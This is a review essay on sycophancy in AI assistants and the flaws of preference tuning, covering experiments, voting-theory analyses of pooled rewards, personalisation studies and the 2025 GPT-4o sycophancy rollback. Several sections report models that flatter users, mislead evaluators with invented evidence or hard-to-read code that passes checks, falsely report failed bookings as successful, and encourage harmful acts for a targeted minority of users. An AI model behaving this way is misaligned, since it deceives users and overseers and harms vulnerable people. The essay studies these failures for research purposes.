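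People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to come back. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one on enjoyment and on how hard people thought. Hall and Hart read the longer and deeper messages as a sign of mental effort, which they probably are, though people also write at length when defending themselves. People may also feel they have learned something when they haven't, and the experiment did not follow up on whether anyone made a better decision.

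Another set of experiments separates the effects of an agreeable chatbot's validation from those of its one-sided facts. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* reports that such chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting facts from one side, but that users enjoyed them mainly for the validation. If these findings hold up, an assistant could keep much of what people like about agreement and still give them the facts on both sides.

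### Three weeks of advice

All of these experiments measured people straight after one conversation, so they could have missed later changes. Someone who felt vindicated at first may have apologised by evening, perhaps because a friend told them to. A longer experiment from 2026 addresses this limitation and includes the neutral condition that Cheng's experiments lack.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people in the United States to an agreeing, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked topics on which the user might be doing something unwise, because agreement could do damage there. GPT-4o tends to agree even when not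 instructed to, so the neutral version's replies went through a second pass that removed affirming language.

Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeing chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social contacts (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and their preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker. However, they spent no less time with other people, and the groups did not differ detectably in intellectual humility, emotional well-being or how understood they felt by other people.

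These effects are small, and the one on social satisfaction comes from an exploratory measure, one of many. They also differ from what the single-conversation studies might suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for more direct harm in a separate study, in which 1,099 people each had one conversation about a conflict. Those who talked with the agreeing chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked with the neutral one. Blame isn't quite the same as unwillingness to apologise, but the result suggests that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot.

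The experiment lasted three weeks, so it can't show what happens over years. Its chatbot also kept no memory of earlier conversations, whereas many commercial assistants now do. But harm doesn't always take time to build up, because a single conversation can sometimes influence a major decision. In a South Korean government survey that Lee describes, 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for counselling or mental health. Of those 449, 17.8% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey did not establish whether the assistants had agreed too readily or whether the decisions were bad.

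### Wrong answers that pass for right ones

Cheng's and Ibrahim's teams used prompts to set the chatbot's manner. Their experiments show what people reward, and training on such rewards could well make an assistant more agreeable, but neither team trained a model to test this. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter later published in *Science*, credits Cheng's experiments with establishing a causal link between "model alignment strategies and downstream human behavior". There is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects people's behavior, but testing the effect of alignment strategies would require changing the training. Hall and Hart's study of a default chatbot couldn't test this either, because they had no version of it from before preference tuning.

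Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested models before and after RLHF on tasks with known answers. One model answered questions about long passages and another wrote programs. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers checked whether those judgments were right.

After RLHF, people approved more of the answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. If half of the answers were wrong both before and after tuning, and people judged the right answers as they did before, a 24.1-point rise would lift overall approval by about 12 points. The developer would see an improvement even though the model gave no more right answers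 than before.

No one instructed the models to deceive. The tuned reading model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the tuned programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but still passed the checks people tried. Because a wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a right one, training led the models to exploit the kind of weakness seen in earlier experiments by Hosking and colleagues, where annotators overlooked errors in confidently written replies.

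In a further test, Wen and colleagues replaced the imperfect reward with a perfect one, rewarding the reading model only for correct answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Both models then gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. The reading model's explanations had become unconvincing, since the reward didn't depend on them, and people often said they were unsure. The comparison is good evidence that the models had learned to mislead because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning in general. Rewarding correctness alone also has a drawback, because a user who can't tell that an answer is right may not act on it.

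The researchers compared the same models before and after preference tuning, so these findings are about the tuning itself. They apply most clearly to tasks where judges don't have enough time to check the replies. With much more time, the judges would presumably have caught more of the errors, but the pay and pace of ordinary annotation don't allow for that.

### Judging a reply after its consequences

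Liang and colleagues, whose shopping assistant learned during RLHF to claim product features it had no information about, had already proposed a remedy in *RLHS* (2025). In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator judges a reply only after seeing a simulated account of what happened when the user followed it. The simulation continues through the purchase, whereas the look-ahead labels for clarifying questions stop at the end of the conversation.

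Suppose a shopper wants a kettle with a temperature control and asks an assistant whether a particular model has one. The assistant doesn't know, but 40% of similar models do. If it says the kettle has the control, the shopper is delighted and rates the reply 5 out of 5, though the claim has a 60% chance of being false. If it admits that it doesn't know and suggests checking the listing, the shopper gives it 3. Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to claim that products have features when it doesn't know whether they do.

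Now let the shopper rate the replies after a simulated purchase. Following the false assurance, 40% of shoppers get what they wanted and give 5, while 60% find no control and give 1, for an average of

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6

The shoppers who checked the listing end up with a suitable kettle after a little trouble and give a rating of 4, so the honest reply now scores higher. A false claim can still raise the shopper's expectations, but that no longer earns a reward because the kettle stays the same. The simulator doesn't need data on which kettles have the control, as long as about six in ten of its simulated purchases disappoint.

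*RLHS* reports results from three advisory tasks, in simulation and with human participants. Users of the hindsight-trained assistants had better outcomes than users of assistants trained on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction stayed high. Training on one task also seemed to improve behaviour on others. This is direct evidence about preference tuning because the assistants differed in their training signal. Encouragingly, honesty reduced satisfaction very little, although people judging a purchase may mind bad news less than people judging their own conduct.

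The method suits shopping unusually well because one fact about the product largely determines whether the advice was good. To simulate the aftermath of the Christmas announcement, a model would have to predict how a grieving sister-in-law responds to an apology, both at first and a month later. If the simulator shares the assistant's tendency to side with the user, the simulated sister-in-law will reconcile with the user and the agreeable reply will again score higher. The paper acknowledges that a simple query may not capture long chains of cause and effect, and suggests simulations that adapt to the user and the context.

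### Comfort and the right to choose it

A person who has just had an argument may want sympathy rather than a judgement on who was right. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* takes its title from users who recognise the flattery and like it anyway. If the purpose of a conversation is to feel better for an evening, a reply that achieves this has fully served the user, even if they learned nothing. Ibrahim's participants did feel better after talking with the agreeing chatbot.

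The comfort people get from a reply is a better reason for an assistant to be kind than for it to agree with them. In Cheng's live chat, both versions of GPT-4o had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, but only one took the user's side. An assistant can tell someone that the evening sounds miserable without telling them that they were right. People still preferred the version that also took their side. But after three weeks, people with the agreeing chatbot were emotionally no better off than those with the neutral or challenging one.

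It can also seem paternalistic to train an assistant away from replies that people prefer. Adults choose their own friends, newspapers and advisers, many of them flattering, and a developer who overrules a similar choice of assistant is claiming to know better. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one, saying that it had understood them best. The researchers conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, and that prevention will depend mainly on changing the models. Someone who finds such training paternalistic could conclude from the same figures that most people got what they wanted.

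Whether that is so depends on what people thought they were choosing. John Stuart Mill opposed interfering with people for their own good, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he made an exception for a man about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Stopping him doesn't override his wishes, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, a person who wants an outside opinion and gets their own back hasn't chosen flattery, and there are signs that this happens to users of agreeable chatbots. In the experiments that PsyPost describes, people tended to see the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as heavily biased. Some of Cheng's participants praised the agreeing model for its objectivity, about as often as others praised the critical one.

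Ibrahim's 500 participants didn't knowingly choose flattery either. The chatbots were labeled Models A, B and C, and each conversation lasted three turns. A fairer test of what people want would describe each style before they choose, then ask them again after they had lived with the advice for some weeks. Judging by TechRadar's readers, some would still pick the flattering chatbot, and it is hard to see what right a developer would have to stop them when nobody else is affected.

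A quarrel usually affects someone besides the user. The person who doesn't get an apology had no part in choosing the chatbot, so protecting their interests isn't paternalism towards the user. Developers can't avoid the issue by leaving the model alone, because if they let it follow users' ratings by default, they are still deciding how often it will object. The hindsight method has the advantage of relying on the user's own judgement, given later and with more information, rather than an expert's. For a quarrel, though, the developer would still have to decide whether a simulation of the other person should rate the reply too.

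## One reward for people who want different things

Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer long answers and 40% badly need short ones, perhaps because they are reading a phone with dough on their hands. Getting a long answer instead of a short one is a gain of 1 for each person in the first group and a loss of 3 for each person in the second. If everyone picks the reply that suits them, long answers win 60% of comparisons. But their average effect is

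0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

An assistant that always wrote long answers would therefore serve its users worse, on average, than one that always wrote short ones. The comparisons don't show this, because a click records which reply a person prefers but not by how much. More clicks from the same people would only confirm the 60/40 split, which optimisation can turn into long answers nearly every time.

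Several research groups think that pooling different people's choices into one reward is a basic flaw in preference tuning. Their theoretical argument is sound, but in an experiment with 530 people, tuning a model to each person separately improved very little on pooled tuning.

### How a reward model counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward learning ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared.

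With only two candidates, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. With more, the result can depend on which other candidates are included. Suppose the developer's model also produces a second, clumsier short answer. The 60% rank the long answer first, the good short one second and the clumsy one last. The 40% rank the good short answer first, the clumsy one second and the long one last. The long answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 0.6. The good short answer beats the long one 40% of the time and the clumsy one every time, so it averages 0.7 and now gets the highest reward, even though nobody's preference between the original two answers has changed. If the extra candidate had been a clumsy long answer, the good long answer would have won easily.

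Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imagined assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the assistant to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

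Pooling ranks replies by average benefit if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every reply. It can misrank them when one reply matters far more to some people than the other replies do, as the grant information does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

They partly remedy this by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the reply itself explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness labels, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 53% when it was trained on both without information about which was which. Developers can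 therefore use the method to detect that a dataset mixes different standards, but not to find out which user wants which reply.

### What inconsistency reveals

The opening example assumes that people always pick the reply that suits them. Real annotators waver, and wavering can carry some information about intensity. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own gain or loss as the gap in scores. People in the first group then choose the long answer 73% of the time, and people in the second choose it 5% of the time. Long answers win

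0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.46

of the comparisons, so the pooled reward correctly favours short ones. People with a mild preference waver more, which reduces their influence. If everyone chose more decisively, this advantage would shrink. Once the first group picked long answers more than about 83% of the time, long answers would win again.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much benefit pooling can lose when people choose in this noisy way. They divide the highest average benefit any permitted model could provide by the average benefit the tuned model provides. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and d measures how sharply people's choices respond to them. When d is large and each person supplies one comparison, this ratio can reach about d/2 in the worst case with every method. With RLHF it can reach at least about d, and far more when the model also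 has to stay close to the reference model.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the d/2 limit. It resembles the self-competing method that Shani and colleagues used for whole lessons. These results are all worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit a typical assistant loses.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that even if the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly described each person's choices, it could still fail to describe the pooled choices of a group whose preferences differ.

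### Asking how much people care

A more direct solution is to ask people how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one reply with another, across more than 25,000 pairs. In one pair, the worse reply to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message, and the annotator valued the improvement at 6.34. In another, both replies explained "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative. That improvement was worth 0.13, yet an ordinary dataset would record both pairs the same way, as one win for the better reply.

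The annotators reported that naming an amount made each pair take roughly 6 to 10% longer. Whitfill and Slocum also report that models trained on the amounts did better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, than models trained only on choices. But the money was hypothetical, and people may spend imaginary money more freely than their own.

The method weighs mistakes against each other better than it weighs people against each other. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled each annotator's amounts by how widely those amounts varied. This stops annotators who give large amounts from dominating, but it also removes any real difference between someone who cares a lot about most replies and someone who hardly cares. They say they want to serve the developer's preferences rather than combine those of many people.

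### When the user says what they want

Pooling would matter less if users stated their preferences in the prompt and reward models scored replies accordingly. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models do this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail, then wrote a separate prompt to suit each reply. For example, a terse, formal reply is matched with a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and a chatty one with a request for help explaining it to teenagers at a safety workshop.

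Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting a language model separately for each way of prompting it to score replies. The best, a large Qwen model prompted to rank all four replies, picked the right one 49.27% of the time. The best purpose-built reward model scored 49.16%. Each reply is correct for exactly one of the four prompts, so a reward model that chose the same reply whatever the stated preference would score 25%. Following the stated preference about a third of the time and guessing otherwise would match the best result.

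The two leading models differed much more in stability. When the researchers reworded a prompt twice without changing its meaning, the purpose-built model ranked the four replies the same way all three times in 58% of cases, while the Qwen model did so in only 16%. Language models wrote both the prompts and the replies, so some of the intended matches may be less clear to a person than to the model that wrote them. Still, the test shows that collecting more information about users won't be enough if the reward model uses it poorly.

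*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely where annotators disagreed, and where the replies were about equally good. The study collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests, and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs. Some of that drop is to be expected from any scorer, because when people rate a set of replies almost equally, there is little real variation to track and chance affects the averages more.

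### Tuning a model to each person

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested directly whether people prefer a model tuned to them. They began with PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues had searched for inconsistent ratings. For that dataset, 1,500 people in 2023 described how they wanted an AI to behave, talked with a range of models and rated the replies. Two years later, 530 of them returned, born in 52 countries and living in 32, though almost half lived in Britain or the United States.

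Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already preference-tuned.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings together.
- The individual model used the same ratings but also learned ten artificial tokens for each person, which go in front of that person's prompts and steer the replies.
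- The prompted model was an untuned Llama, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, that received a written description of the person. Some descriptions gave only demographic facts, while others included a summary of the person's past preferences written by GPT-4o.

Participants typed an opening message, saw one reply from each of the four models and picked their favourite. They then talked with all four for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and saying how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. They did this four times, once on any subject they liked and once each on their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had not covered emotional wellbeing.

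| Model | Favourite first reply | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one in all four kinds of conversation. Individual tuning added only 1.46 points out of 100 to the pooled model's rating, so about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on everyone's combined preferences. The difference between the two tuned models' ratings was statistically significant, but their chances of ranking first after the full conversation did not differ detectably.

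This is serious evidence against the view that pooling is the main reason preference tuning falls short. If people's wishes conflicted as sharply as in the example of long and short answers, a model given each person's history should have done much better than one that averaged everyone's preferences. The participants had varied backgrounds, and 92% agreed that the wishes they had written two years earlier still represented them. Kirk and colleagues had expected that pooling such a diverse group might make the model worse for each individual, but they found no sign of this.

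### What the tuned models did differently

Much of the pooled model's advantage may come from its longer replies. The generic model's first replies averaged 306 characters, and the tuned models' averaged 355. Across all four models, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57. At that rate, 49 more characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The pooled model's odds were 1.31 times the generic model's, and the individual model's were 1.46 times, so length could account for most of the pooled model's advantage and a little over half of the individual model's. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual model kept a significant lead over the generic one, while the pooled model lost more of its lead.

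A preference for longer replies is not necessarily a bias here, because these replies were very short. When a reply is only about 50 words long, a second sentence of advice may be useful.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the replies from 1 to 10 on four traits. They then estimated how each trait related to participants' ratings, holding length and the other traits constant.

| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per point of the trait |
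| --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Willingness to take a position | −0.11 | No clear effect |

Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences. Tuning increased it the most, but specificity predicted ratings most strongly. Multiplying the two columns gives 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. By this rough estimate, more than half of the trait-related gain came from concrete, tailored content, which is a conversational virtue. The rest came from traits that people may like at the time and regret later. These are correlations, so they don't prove that changing a trait would change the rating by that amount.

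People's explicit judgements and their behaviour often favoured different models. Ratings and subscription prices agreed on the best model 72% of the time. But these two explicit judgements agreed with behavioural signals, such as which model a person wrote to first or how much they typed to it, only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Behaviour isn't necessarily the better guide, because someone may write a lot to a model either because it is interesting or because it keeps misunderstanding them.

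### What the small gap leaves open

The 1.46-point gap may be small because people want much the same things from an assistant, or because the method learned too little about what each of them wants. PRISM contains an average of about 46 ratings per person, from about five conversations. That may be enough to learn that someone likes a friendly tone, but not how they want to be told bad news about their health. A method that learned more from each rating could find a larger gap.

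Some conflicts also had little chance to appear in the PRISM data. The original models had instructions to keep their replies under 50 words, so participants never had to choose between a short answer and a page of advice, a choice on which annotators often disagree. The pooled model may also have personalised its answers to some extent. People who want different things often ask about different things, so a model can learn to answer questions about religion differently from questions about tax. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could have helped the pooled model if participants returned to their old subjects.

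An average can also hide a large gain for a minority. If individual tuning helped 5% of participants by 29 points and did nothing for the others, the average gain would be the same 1.46 points. The average therefore doesn't show how much individual tuning would help the applicants who need to know about the Pell Grant.

The generic model was already preference-tuned, so the experiment measured only the effect of further tuning on more varied data. Any harm from pooling people's preferences in Meta's original tuning would already have been present in the starting model. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports a possible sign of such harm. Galatolo and Beloucif compared small models' internal activations for the replies that PRISM participants chose and rejected. The two sets of activations had distinct centres in a raw model, but the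 distinction was much weaker or absent after standard tuning. With more conventional datasets, tuning made the distinction stronger. This suggests that standard tuning can make a model less sensitive to preferences unlike those it learned from, although a difference in activations need not change what the model writes.

All the tuned models in *PRISM-X* had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest assistants. This matters most for the prompted model's poor results. Commercial assistants usually personalise by adding information about the user to the prompt, and larger models may use that information better. The prompted model also wrote the shortest replies, which explains much of its low score.

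*ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) tested three other models with and without a relevant past conversation with the same user in the prompt. In one case, a user had asked for an analysis of who uses a product and how, instead of its market share, and six weeks later asked about a different product. Including the past conversation made answers fit such preferences better, by 0.20 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but also raised the share of answers with fabricated evidence from 5.8% to 10.1%. A model may invent evidence when the past conversation shows that the user likes detailed evidence. The 66 test cases came from only two people, one of them an author, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

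Participants in *PRISM-X* also cared about how an assistant learns their preferences. They rated the acceptability of methods based on their explicit choices and statements at 74 out of 100, and that of methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history at 53. The individual model learned from explicit ratings, which is the kind of method they preferred.

### Simulated users and real ones

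Most research on personalised tuning uses language models in place of users, as did most attempts to teach assistants to ask clarifying questions. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and written statements. GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's four real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

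Averaged over all participants, the simulated preferences correlated with the real ones at 0.99 and 0.98. These correlations are limited evidence of accuracy, because there were only four models and some of the gaps between them were wide. The version given the real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the individual one, which was the wrong answer to the study's main question.

The simulators did much worse at predicting individuals. They named the participant's favourite model 40% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32% after holding their own conversations, compared with 25% by guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A developer could therefore use these simulators to detect a large difference between models, but not to find out whether personalisation works for a particular person.

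The order in which the models were listed also affected the simulators far more than it affected real participants. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model listed best 45% of the time and the last 7% of the time. Real participants ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time.

Simulated users also differed from real people during the conversation by writing polished, wordy messages, repeating details from their profiles and readily agreeing with the assistant. They averaged 3.4 on a 10-point scale of sycophancy towards the assistant, compared with 1.2 for real people. With real people, more sycophancy from either side tended to lead to more from the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the assistant became slightly less so. Testing an assistant on simulated users could therefore miss mutual sycophancy that escalates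 with real ones. Kirk and colleagues used simple prompting and GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so better simulators may behave more like real people.

### Why replies sound alike

Pooling could also make an assistant's replies more uniform. If the assistant always gives the reply with the highest pooled reward, people with unusual tastes can no longer get a reply they like even by luck. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models. They converted the replies into vectors and measured how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. Different models often gave similar replies too. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

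Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. The original study used replies to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these have a similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess uniformity remains. The river metaphor appeared in 90% of the replies they rechecked from the original models.

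Neither study compared the models' answers with people's, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The studies also didn't compare models before and after preference tuning. Jiang and colleagues say the cause may be shared training data or text copied from other models, among other possibilities. Pooled preferences could produce the same pattern, as the 60/40 example suggests, but these results can't show that they did.

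The models can produce more variety than they usually do. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors on twelve subjects and reworded the request in several ways, such as telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. Among replies they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

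## Training on users' own reactions or on written standards

One possible remedy for the faults of paid comparisons is to train on users' own reactions, since a user who follows advice about bread dough knows whether the bread rose, while an annotator can only guess whether the advice was good. Another is to write down what a good reply looks like and have a model grade replies against that text.

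### What a reaction reveals

A user can click thumbs up or down on a reply, add an emoji, ask for another attempt, reword the request, correct the assistant in the next message, or leave. Most people don't click anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks, and they left a thumbs up or down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%). *UXBench* (2026) also found explicit feedback extremely sparse in a sample of 400,000 turns. Other actions are more common but harder to interpret. For example, someone may share a reply because they admire it or want to complain about it.

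The people who click are not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs that users gave Claude, warns that very good and very bad exchanges may be over-represented. Some of the worst replies may be missing, though. In the user study *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful replies. When a reply seemed harmful, some saw the thumbs as a simple vote and looked for a way to report the problem instead.

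Users' thumbs-up ratings can also repeat the annotators' bias against clarifying questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in commercial use, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. Reward models trained on these ratings scored wordy answers above questions. Unlike an annotator, the user has seen what the question led to, but the rating credits only the last reply. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the assistant was saying thank you and good night, so the reward models learned to favour flattery. After an attempt to optimise directly for these signals failed, the developers used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies.

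### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, and released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

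OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

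A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.5 above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1 point higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the honest reply leads by 0.2 in combined reward. With β at 0.1 and both replies equally likely before tuning, the ideal tuned model flatters 12% of the time. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply leads by 0.1 and the model flatters 73% of the time.

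Offline tests generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it chose to rely on the users' approval.

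By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to try some models with volunteers first. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose among several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction may not be enough of a safeguard, since participants in Ibrahim's three-week experiment still found the agreeing chatbot more helpful than the neutral one.

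OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The episode is therefore good evidence that users can approve of a model that has a serious fault, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the fault.

### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta made a cleaner comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B assistant that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to "love" reactions, the heart emojis users could attach to a reply. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, although people who already like an assistant would probably both give more hearts and keep using it.

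Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether users would react to a response with a heart. It combined this model's score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, then gave each version of the resulting chatbot at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies that received a heart | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.128% |
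| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on users' reactions increased hearts by 9.7% and 28%. The larger gain is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentage changes in Bradley-Terry scores aren't meaningful; only the gap between two scores is. The larger gap, 0.25, implies that annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time. That is a noticeable loss across all conversations, though the few people who clicked may also represent many satisfied users who didn't.

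The tuned assistants were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also ended their replies with about half as many questions, such as "How can I help you further?" In one example, a user says the day is going badly. Both the original reply and the one with a higher predicted chance of a heart ask whether the user would like to talk about it. The original then ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the other ends by offering resources. Losing a routine offer of help matters little, but ending with resources gives an unhappy person less encouragement to talk.

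The most heavily tuned version sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even to gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. At that rate, the extra goodbyes would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2%, so most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that the model was likely to be useful only for tone and style.

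### When a few users reward harm

Users often reveal a good deal about themselves before rating a reply, whereas paid annotators usually reveal little. An assistant trained on users' ratings could therefore learn to treat people differently according to what each will reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The training method learns from individual replies marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of replies.

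In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most of them rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. The problem would be hard to see in an average, because even if all of the 2% switched from disapproving to approving, the overall approval rate would rise by only 2 percentage points.

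In another setting, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice but made the model score better on standard safety tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, however, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip instead. A version of the filter that followed a list of written principles was not clearly better than the others.

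The researchers built these settings to reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real users would reward it. It does show that a developer can't rely on good average ratings or standard sycophancy tests to detect harm to a small group.

### Learning from the next message

When a user asking about dough writes, "no, it's in the tin already", the developer can learn far more from that correction than from a thumbs-down. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat. Users tried again with added feedback or detail in 26.5% of messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries of this kind.

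Jin and colleagues tested two ways to use such logs. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a reply using the user's next message, and DPO trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original reply. In the second, a model summarised each user's past conversations, and a reward model used the summary to pick the best and worst of 64 new replies. Ten people compared the tuned models with the original model on 50 turns each and preferred the tuned ones 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

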